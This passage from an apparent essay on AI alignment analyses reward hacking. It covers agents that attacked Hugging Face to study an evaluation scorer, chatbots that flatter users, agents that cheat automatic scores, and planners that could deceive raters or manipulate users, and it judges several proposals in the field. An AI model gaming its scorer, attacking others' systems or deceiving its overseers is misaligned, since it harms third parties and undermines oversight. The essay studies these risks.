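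The most striking case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. An evaluation normally gives a model no reward to learn from, so any focus on the scorer presumably came from earlier training.

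This behaviour has two plausible explanations. Agents that examined their tests may have scored better during training, which would have strengthened the habit, much as training might strengthen flattery. Turner's account of reward predicts this without assuming that the agents wanted reward. Alternatively, the agents may have learned to pursue good scores as a goal, and investigated the scorer because it determined the score.

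Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by testing agents under unfamiliar kinds of scoring. An agent acting from habit should mostly repeat tricks like those that worked in training, while an agent pursuing the score should look for new tricks and drop old ones that no longer raise the score. METR's finding seems to fit the second explanation slightly better, because the agents went to such lengths to learn about a scorer that wasn't part of their training. But it is one incident, and a strong enough habit of investigating tests could have produced it.

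Either explanation is bad for a company that wants to use such agents, because an agent that habitually attacks other people's computers to study a scorer does harm whether or not it wants a higher score. The difference matters more for predicting how stronger systems will behave. An agent that pursues its score has a reason to deceive anyone who might lower it, while a habit may fade if developers stop rewarding it.

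### A verdict on each version

Hibbard's 2001 proposal is *false as stated*. He wanted superintelligent machines to act on predictions of what their recognisers would report, so the proposal itself includes the premises about power and motive. Such a machine could alter people more easily than it could give them good lives, which is enough to refute the proposal without the smiling shapes. His 2004 revision fails for the same reason, because the machine could alter the people whose agreement defined happiness. Hibbard's 2012 admission covered both versions.

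The claim that training on human ratings makes a chatbot *usually* do what its users intend, on questions that raters can judge, is *not refuted*. The objection depends on abilities that the chatbots of the early 2020s did not have, and experience with those chatbots has mostly supported the claim. The stronger claim that such training *always* works is false, because chatbots trained this way sometimes flatter users instead of doing what they intend.

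The same method is *unsupported* for planners that understand the world better than their raters. Christiano's story describes a way it could fail, and success with chatbots is little evidence about systems that could deceive the people rating them. But he didn't claim to know that the failure would occur, and nobody else has shown that it must.

The claim that automatic scores alone will make an agent do its task as intended every time is *false in a particular range of capability*. That range begins where an agent can find and exploit flaws in its scoring, and current agents have reached it. The weaker claim that automatic scores alone usually make an agent do its task as intended can still be defended for now, since Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in only a small share of attempts.

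Silver and Sutton's proposal is *unsupported*. It resembles Hibbard's more than chatbot training does, and they have not explained how users' feedback would correct an agent that has learned to influence it. They also describe the reward function and the agent's planning too loosely for anyone to derive a definite failure. If they specified an agent that simply searches for the plan with the highest predicted user feedback, the verdict would change to *false in a particular range of capability*, starting where the agent could manipulate its users more easily than it could help them.
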